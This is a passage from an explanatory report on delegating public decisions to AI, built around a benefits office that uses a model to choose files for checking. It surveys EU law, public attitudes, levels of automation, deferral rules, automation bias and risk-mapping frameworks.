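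The last reason to keep a decision with people is that they would otherwise lose the skill to make it. Floridi and colleagues give the examples of medical diagnosis and aviation, where a society that no longer had skilled people would be in danger if the AI malfunctioned or somebody attacked it. Assessments of single purchases tend to miss this risk, because one hospital's purchase is not enough to deskill a profession.

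The office can find out whether its caseworkers have much skill at choosing files that could be lost. For years they have chosen 1,500 files while another 500 were drawn at random, so the office can compare how often files in each group contained errors. If caseworkers did hardly better than chance, their instinct is not worth preserving. If they did much better, the office could let them keep choosing some of the files. Either way, they would still practise reading payslips and leases, because they would carry out every check.

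The main objection to all four reasons is that a worse human decision also wrongs people. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) cites research on bail decisions which found that judges' performance was not the upper limit. Suppose that three in ten of the office's current checks find an error, and that five in ten would with the model. The office would then run 1,000 needless checks a year instead of 1,400. Leaving the selection to caseworkers would make 400 more households a year wait for nothing, which would be hard to justify to them on grounds of human dignity.

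This reply depends on evidence that the model is better for these applicants in this office. Even a model that is better on average can do worse for some group. The reply is also weaker against the demand for human consideration, which isn't about accuracy. It seems strong enough to justify a trial of the model for choosing whom to check, at least if the office keeps paying in the meantime. It is much weaker as a case for letting the model refuse a payment, because the applicant then has something to say that no record contains. Many people would have a caseworker review what the machine proposes, but whether such reviews work is part of the question of how much of a task to hand over.

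### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine, of which eight took effect in February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
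- recognising emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely in real time, in public places, for law enforcement
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Most of the practices that Article 5 prohibits would be wrong whoever did them. Deceiving a confused pensioner into a ruinous decision, for example, is wrong with or without software. The article therefore contains few decisions that are acceptable for a person but not for a machine.

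Two of the bans come close to reserving a decision for people. The ban on crime prediction covers assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it allows software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about criminal activity. The ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, but a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the system's output.

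In 2026, lawmakers added the ninth ban, which covers "nudification" apps that produce realistic nude images of real people. Parliament approved the amending law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban starts to apply. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) state that these apps had become so widespread that an explicit ban was urgent. This suggests that the list grows more in response to abuse people have already suffered than from any theory of what machines may do.

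Whether the new ban applies also depends partly on safeguards. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such images. A provider also breaks it by selling a system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes. Deployers break it only if they use a system for that purpose. Two companies could therefore sell similar image generators, and only the one with adequate filters would be acting legally. Even an outright ban can thus require someone to assess a system to determine whether it applies.

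For the benefits office, the closest prohibition is the one on social scoring. It covers evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The office could reasonably argue that the contexts are related, because it would use information from welfare claims to examine welfare claims. It would find it harder to show that four weeks without money is a proportionate response to a history of short jobs. The ban on crime prediction probably doesn't apply, because the model predicts errors and many errors are honest. If the company relabelled the same score "risk of fraud", the office's use of it would be much closer to falling under that ban, since benefit fraud is usually a crime.

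Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions on any subject, depending on how automated they are and how much they affect someone. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. The court looked at what the bank did with the number. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The court therefore counted the score itself as the decision. Otherwise, a lender and a scoring agency could have split the work so that neither was responsible.

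The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that individuals therefore do not have to invoke it. An office that makes such decisions needs a legal basis before it starts. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

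If the benefits office's list counts as an automated decision, the contract exception doesn't fit, and consent means little from somebody who needs the money for rent. The only remaining exception is a national law. In practice, Article 22 therefore leaves the legislature to decide whether to delegate. This is fairly close to what decide-to-delegate requires, but it also lets a majority in parliament permit what the article otherwise forbids.

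Article 22 itself may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that the presidency was still circulating a revised compromise in May.

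### Asking people what they would delegate

Law leaves most tasks open, and surveys are one way to find out what people would delegate to AI. The results depend heavily on whom researchers ask, what tasks they ask about, and how capable they say the AI is.

Lubars and Tan ran an early survey of this kind, several years before ChatGPT. They chose 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner, and recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person rated one task and then chose among no AI, a person in the lead with AI help, AI in the lead with human help, and full automation. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and the rest giving it to someone else. The researchers kept 992 responses, about ten for each task.

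Survey respondents most often wanted a person to lead with help from AI, and no task's average response favored full automation. But they disagreed a great deal about individual tasks. Agreement was 0.06 for tasks they imagined doing themselves and 0.17 for the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With so few answers per task, the survey is much better evidence of the general pattern than of whether AI should do any particular task.

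Trust in the AI's ability and values correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. People were more reluctant to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Ratings of risk, which included how serious a failure would be and whether somebody would have to answer for it, had no statistically significant relationship with what people wanted. The survey therefore doesn't support two of the four moral reasons above, which rest on these features. People may not think about these features unless prompted, although a survey this noisy could also have missed a weak relationship.

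Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to completely take over tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all. Before rating the tasks, they talked about their work in a spoken interview and considered job security and enjoyment. The average rating was above the middle of the five-point scale for 46.1% of the tasks, but in arts, design and media only 17.1% of tasks got a positive rating. The most common reason for wanting AI to take over a task was to free up time for more valuable work.

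The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what AI agents could do. The experts' ratings were only weakly related to what workers wanted, so many tasks fell into what the paper calls a "red light" zone, where AI is capable but workers don't want it. For 47.5% of tasks, workers also preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. However, the question was how much collaboration the task would *need* to be done effectively, so workers who gave high answers may have doubted the AI rather than wanted to stay involved.

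Caseworkers would be well placed to answer such a survey, and might be glad to stop choosing files, but the survey would not include applicants. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may hide their views because they fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance.

### When better performance does not help

Neither survey shows whether people object to AI as such or merely doubt that it works. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed *Performance or Principle* (2025) to separate the two. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. A separate scale measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using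 AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits.

The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the superior version. About 12% stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. According to the abstract and scores reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), clergy scored highest for moral repugnance, at 5.91 out of 7, followed by childcare workers, and file clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Administrative law judges and hearing officers, who decide cases such as benefit appeals, scored 5.62, almost as high as marriage therapists. The institute also lists fraud examiners among the occupations where people reject capable AI on moral grounds.

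These last two occupations are close to the work of the benefits office, but each combines different tasks. A fraud examiner picks files, reads documents, interviews people and writes findings. Someone who is repelled by the idea of an automated fraud examiner may be thinking of the interviews and not care whether software picks the files. The scores give the office good reason to keep appeals with people, but little guidance on the weekly list.

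The rise from 30% to 58% comes from the same people answering two hypothetical questions, the second of which told them to assume that the AI was better. It does not show a change in opinion over time. Outside a survey, people would have to be convinced that the AI was better, so the trust that Lubars and Tan measured would matter. Riley says in an article reposted as SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may be less comfortable once automation happens and there is more at stake. The survey did not ask respondents about their own jobs.

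Researchers can also ask people directly whether they object on principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures agreement with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It leaves out accuracy, civilian casualties and what an enemy might do. It therefore identifies people who say they object on principle, but cannot show how many would still object if the weapon spared more civilians than human soldiers do. Friis and Riley do ask a comparable question about jobs. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025) takes a third approach. The researchers asked people to explain their views on ten uses of AI and say what conditions would change their minds. This is probably the most useful format for an office designing a system, because the office can act on a condition such as "only if they keep paying me".

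### What a majority can decide

Surveys like these can show a government where people would still object even if the software improved, and can raise objections that experts overlooked. They cannot establish whether a model is accurate or make it fair to the people it burdens. The office checks one application in ten, and most residents of the city never apply for welfare. Residents could therefore approve the list by a huge margin in a poll even if hardly any of those voting would ever wait for a payment because of it.

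Relying on public sentiment would also protect some workers better than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations whose automation people resist tend to pay more and employ disproportionately high shares of White workers and women. If a government reserved jobs for humans based on this resistance, it would do little to protect workers such as file clerks.

A *citizens' panel* deals with some of these problems. The organisers choose residents by lot, adjusting the group to resemble the population, and give them several days to hear evidence, question experts and agree on recommendations. Members learn what a system does before they judge it, and can attach conditions. Two citizens' juries in England in 2019, held partly for the country's data protection regulator, considered whether AI should have to explain its decisions even if that made it somewhat less accurate. Jurors tended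 to put accuracy first in medical cases, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll about "AI decisions" in general would not have shown this difference.

Panels are small, their organisers choose the witnesses and the question, and governments can usually ignore the result. A panel drawn from the whole city might also include nobody who has ever had a payment withheld. The benefits office could reserve half the seats for people who have, which would make the panel less representative of the city but much better informed about waiting for a payment. The office would still need workshops with applicants about the harms of this particular model, because the panel has the broader job of deciding which steps the city may automate and under what conditions.

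The office should also call the panel back after a year and show it what the checks found, including the random ones. Members who accepted the list because they expected fewer needless checks could then see whether there were fewer and, if not, recommend that the city take the decision back.

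## How much of a task to hand over

Even if the panel approves the weekly list, the city still has to decide how much of the work the software should do. The software could rank the applications and leave the choice to caseworkers, or it could choose the files, request the payslips and stop the payments before anyone has reviewed the case. Any task that people may delegate can be delegated to different degrees, and engineers have tried to describe these degrees since the early years of air traffic control.

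### From a list of strengths to a scale

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. It contained eleven statements now known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would give each task to whichever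 does it better.

Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and much of the human column is now out of date. A database stores more than any clerk can remember, and the office's model found its patterns inductively, from five years of checks. A more lasting criticism is that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable, although automating one part of a job changes the rest of it. A caseworker who picks files herself looks for signs of trouble as she reads, but once she receives a list she has to decide whether to override a number, which nobody in the office has practised. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list leaves out much, including job satisfaction, time pressure and organisational context. They defend it as a rough theory that people automate mostly because the machine performs better.

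In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
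4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and set a level of automation for each, because a single level is too crude for most systems. The four levels would differ greatly under the office's current plan.

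| Function | What would happen at the office | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The software takes the data from the form and from earlier claims | High |
| Analysing it | The model produces a score and gives no reasons | High |
| Deciding whom to check | A listed file gets a check unless a caseworker removes it and records why | About level 6 |
| Acting | Caseworkers request documents, run the check and decide what to pay | Low |

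The office could truthfully tell the public that a caseworker decides every payment, but that describes only the last row of the table. The table also leaves out the 18,000 applications that never reach the list. Caseworkers could take files off the list but not add any, so the decision not to check somebody would be close to level 10. Letting caseworkers add files would change this and take little extra work.

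Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers first ask how a given level of automation affects people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and skills, and then consider how reliable the automation is and what its mistakes would lead to. The office could, for example, automate the analysis as planned but lower the decision to level 3, with the software proposing three files for every one that caseworkers choose. Caseworkers would keep practising choosing files, but would have to read 6,000 a year instead of 2,000.

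Critics say the scale wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. A good autopilot, for example, is both highly automated and easy to overrule. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database to carry them out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

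Suppose the office later considers using an agent to run the checks themselves. With the caseworker as operator, the agent would do only what she asked, such as summarising a lease. As collaborators, they would split the file, and she could take over the agent's part at any time. With her as consultant, the agent would run the check and ask her questions about an unusual tenancy. With her as approver, the agent would contact her only when it was stuck or needed a signature, for instance before it reduced a payment. As an observer, she could read its activity log and switch it off.

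Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. They propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Evaluators would find this level by running the agent alone on a series of tasks, then adding human help step by step until it passed a predetermined threshold. This seems better than relying on the developer's description, because an agent may not keep to the role its developer intended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the five levels to sort organisations' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

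Neighbouring levels can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever arrives without checking it, and that an agent that needs one click to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none. The levels describe the control of the user, who here is the caseworker. They give the applicant no role, so the office would have to decide separately when she may speak to a person.

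### When to pass a case to a person

A level applies to a whole task, but some of its cases are much harder than others. *Deferral* is a rule by which a system passes particular cases to a person. Suppose the office is considering software that checks whether an applicant's payslips and lease agree with the form. For each file, the software gives an answer and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. A caseworker could read the documents instead.

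Let *m* be the probability that the software is wrong about this file, *h* the probability that the caseworker would be wrong, *C* the cost of an error, and *r* the cost of the caseworker's time. Leaving the file to the software costs *m* × *C* on average. Passing it on costs *h* × *C* + *r*, since the office pays for the review whatever it finds. The office should therefore pass the file to a caseworker when

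*m* × *C* > *h* × *C* + *r*

Dividing both sides by *C* gives *m* > *h* + *r*/*C*.

If an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 30 euros and caseworkers are wrong about 5% of files, the threshold for sending a file to a caseworker is a software error rate of 5% plus 3%, or 8%. A file with a 12% chance of software error has an expected cost of 120 euros with the software and 80 euros with a caseworker, so it goes to the caseworker. At 6%, the expected costs are 60 and 80 euros, so the file stays with the software even though the caseworker is slightly more accurate. Reviewing a hundred such files would cost 3,000 euros and prevent about one error.

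*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. The early versions left out the reviewer's mistakes. If caseworkers never erred, the threshold would fall to 3%, so an office that overrates its staff will send them too many files. Many systems simply pass on the cases the software is least confident about. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) examines when this falls short. One problem is that people may struggle with the same cases. For example, a caseworker can't read a badly blurred payslip either, and the office would do better to ask for a new copy.

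**Unequal errors.** The software can miss a real discrepancy, so that the office overpays, or raise a false alarm, so that a household waits longer or loses money it was entitled to. Suppose a miss costs 400 euros, a false alarm costs 2,000, and caseworkers are still wrong 5% of the time, whether or not there is a discrepancy. The software should then clear a file on its own only if the chance of a discrepancy is below about 27%. At that point, clearing the file has an expected cost of 108 euros, about the same as a review, which costs 30 euros in time and 78 euros in expected caseworker errors. The software should report a discrepancy on its own only if the chance is above about 97%. If both errors cost 1,000 euros, the limits would be 8% and 92%.

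The outcome therefore depends on who sets the costs. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested deferral on synthetic bank account applications. In their central scenario, turning away an honest applicant cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudster. That ratio may be reasonable for a bank, which loses one customer. If the benefits office used the same ratio, its software would decide against applicants on fairly weak evidence.

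Alves and colleagues also accounted for limited staff time, which the simple rule ignores. Their method assigns a whole batch of cases at once so that nobody exceeds their workload limit. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. If 500 of the office's files exceeded the threshold and staff had time to review only 300, they should review the 300 where doing so would save the most.

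Some designers forbid one kind of automated decision regardless of the formula's result. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system queue cases for human review but not reject anybody on its own. Under the same rule, the software at the benefits office could close a check and release the money when the documents agree, but would have to pass every discrepancy to a caseworker, even at 99%. This costs a little more by the formula, but it seems right because *C* does not include the value of hearing the applicant.

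**Poor estimates.** The rule works only if the software's error estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that it is wrong about 4% of the time on files where it estimates 4%. If it is actually wrong on 12% of those files, it still keeps them, at an expected cost of 120 euros each, when a review would have cost 80. Over 300 such files, the office loses 12,000 euros without noticing, because nobody reads the files the software keeps. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) reports that better-calibrated estimates improved deferral at several review costs. Calibration can also worsen over time, for example when a new rent rule makes old leases a poor guide. The office could detect this by having caseworkers read a random sample of the files the software settled with high confidence.

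**Reviewers who adopt the software's answer.** The 5% error rate for caseworkers assumes that they judge each file for themselves. Suppose they see the software's answer and adopt it in half of the files. A review then removes only half of the difference between *m* and *h* but still costs 30 euros, so the threshold rises from 8% to 11%. If they adopt the answer in four files out of five, it rises to 20%. According to the rule, a manager who notices careless reviews should send caseworkers fewer files, even though sending more may seem safer, or have them read the files without seeing the answer.

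### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A caseworker who checks a flawless application because its score is 94 makes an error of commission. Errors of omission would go unnoticed without the random draw.

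Wrong suggestions attributed to an AI can greatly reduce accuracy, even among specialists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers in this study rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

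*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate in pathology. Experts made 560 assessments with AI advice after recording their own estimates. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or in about 7% of assessments, and used good advice to correct a mistake 29 times. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, since it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Even so, recording an estimate first may well have protected the pathologists from wrong advice. Under time pressure, they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

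Language models add a new difficulty because they can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the misleading citations may have been more common in the harder questions, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

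This complicates improving the office's plan by showing caseworkers the reasons for a score. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A reason such as "irregular work history" would make a score of 94 sound more convincing without giving the caseworker anything to check. She could check a more specific reason in a minute, such as "declared rent is 60 euros higher than in last year's claim for the same flat".

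### Whether people and AI do better together

Most research compares a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Against that same baseline, they tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on creating content. They also did better when the person alone outperformed the AI alone, perhaps because somebody who is good at a task can tell when to ignore advice.

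Most of those systems were conventional predictive models. Newer AI has not yet fixed the problem, though it was reasonable to hope it would, because the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents had searched for, read and coded. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure is based on only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and results varied widely. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments were not designed to show whether the division of labour caused this.

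*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians, from 2024 to 2026, that support the same conclusion. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, while in the other two, physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources. Adding a physician did not reliably improve on the AI alone in any of the three trials.

Which comparison matters depends on what the office would otherwise do. If caseworkers would choose the files alone, the office should check whether they choose better with the score. If it adds caseworkers as a safeguard on an accurate model, it should check whether they improve on the model's choices. The research gives little reason to assume they do.

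The form of the exchange seems to matter a lot. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their performance by about 24 percentage points, and working with a much weaker model, which scored 39%, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve, so they were not just copying its answers. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

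Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people in an older experiment who received advice with an explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The office's score is also one-way advice, and it would come without an explanation. However, the conversations used models that are now well out of date, and a person can add less when working with a model that is nearly always right.

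The evidence closest to the benefits office comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, based on past child welfare records. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

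The social workers used their own judgment as well as the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score directed their attention to other information, such as changes in a family since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to infer this because the county could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide by itself. The teams knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not take into account, and they discussed each case in a group of about five. The office's caseworkers would have neither advantage, because each would work alone with a form and see much the same facts as the model receives.

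### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that governments rely too much on human reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee public algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty or controversial system look acceptable. An agency can adopt the system because a person has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In 2025, Green was still pointing to working conditions, telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

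A benefits tool called Avola illustrates the worry. According to its entry in a public algorithm register, caseworkers make the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a workshop exercise on such entries, in which a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing to quality assurance staff. The office's plan has the same flaw, since a caseworker has to record a reason for removing a file but not for keeping it, so agreeing with the software would always be less work. The office could require a one-sentence explanation for both choices or for neither.

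The child protection trial is good evidence against the broadest reading of Green's argument, because people there used an algorithm well under real pressure. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public review and approve both before adoption. The trial doesn't refute this proposal, and is the kind of evidence Green asks for. The AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but an office still has to find out whether its caseworkers' oversight is effective.

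Other researchers have tried to make the reviewer's job more manageable. One well-supported method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. For example, caseworkers who know that half of the listed files are flawless may look harder for reasons to take one off the list.

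Another approach is to give reviewers something specific to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of US food benefit cases before payment. Reviewers used risk scores to choose which cases to open and AI flags to find a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two. Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions that a reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a case and succeeds half the time, but needs only five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Nobody has yet measured these figures for such a tool, although the advantage remained when Chohlas-Wood varied them. Flags cannot reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned, but they would suit the benefits office well because a caseworker could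 settle many of them with one question to the applicant instead of a four-week check.

The office could test its own oversight before any applicant depends on it. It could mix 100 old applications that past checks found flawless with others that contained errors, and give all of them high scores. Only half of the caseworkers would see the scores, and every caseworker would mark the files they would remove from the list. If those without scores removed 40 of the flawless files and those with scores removed 10, the office should hide the score until caseworkers have decided, or stop counting their review as a safeguard.

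## Finding the harms a system could cause

Besides testing whether caseworkers would take flawless applications off the list, the office needs to find out what else could go wrong, and for whom. This work, called *risk mapping*, produces a list of possible harms that have not yet been scored. A useful entry names a person, a harm and how the system would lead to it, such as "a tenant misses the rent because the office withholds her payment during a check".

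A harm missing from an assessment's initial list will probably be missing from every later step, yet the search for harms tends to get little attention. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools that found far less work on discovering harms than on evaluating technical performance.

### Describing the system and its setting

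The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most organisations would start with Map once they have settled who is responsible for what. It has five parts:

- the context, including the system's purpose, its users, the laws and norms that apply, and how much risk the organisation will accept
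- the type of system, including the limits of what it knows and how people will use and oversee its output
- its expected benefits and costs, compared with suitable benchmarks
- the risks and benefits of each component, including software and data from other companies
- the effects on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society

An organisation that has done all this should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or use the system. NIST's *Map* suggests looking for alternatives that don't use AI. The benefits office, for example, could ask every applicant to attach a recent payslip. *Map* also suggests considering a "no-go" if the risks are prohibitively difficult to map. This is good advice for an office whose supplier won't explain its model, because the missing information would otherwise shorten the list of harms and make the system look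 safer.

NIST describes what an organisation should know after looking for harms, but lets the organisation choose how to look. NIST is revising its framework and plans to update the suggested actions afterwards.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on the written assessment in May 2025. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42005, has headings for the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, models, the place and languages of use, the people affected, benefits and harms, and failures and foreseeable misuse. It includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template. ISO (2025) lists the published first edition at 181 Swiss francs, a price that will deter most applicants who want to know how the office should have assessed them.

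Filling in such headings already reveals some harms.

| Heading | At the benefits office | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find errors that lead to overpayment | People who claim too little by mistake are no longer found, because the random draw ends |
| Setting | Most tenants pay rent monthly | A four-week wait will usually include a rent day |
| People affected | Applicants, their families and caseworkers, but also relatives who lend them money | A grandmother lends her savings and cannot pay her own bills |
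| Foreseeable misuse | A caseworker treats a high score as proof of dishonesty | An applicant loses money over an honest mistake |
| Unintended use | The city's housing department asks for the scores | A high score counts against somebody who needs a flat |
| Benefits | Fewer needless checks, if the model is accurate | Some districts may get more checks even if the total falls |

The last two kinds of use need separate rows because the standard defines misuse narrowly. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), limits "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to what can result from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended* users. Caseworkers are intended users but the housing department is not, so a team that considered only this kind of misuse would overlook the department's request.

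### Working through a taxonomy

One way to search for harms is to go through an existing taxonomy and ask whether the system could cause each category of harm. The team needs a description of the system and a good taxonomy, and ends up with a list of harms sorted by category.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest collection of AI risks for this purpose. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 sources (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The researchers searched academic databases, followed references and asked experts for further documents. They sorted the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains, and separately by whether a person or an AI causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises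 before or after deployment.

A sensible approach for the benefits office is to go through the 24 subdomains, discard those that clearly don't apply, such as weapon development, and read only the entries for the rest instead of all 1,725. Filtering for unintentional risks that arise after deployment shortens the list further, but the team should remove that filter once to look for deliberate abuse. Under "Unequal performance across groups", the team would ask whether the model is wrong more often about people with several short jobs. Under "Compromise of privacy", it might ask who else in the building can see the scores.

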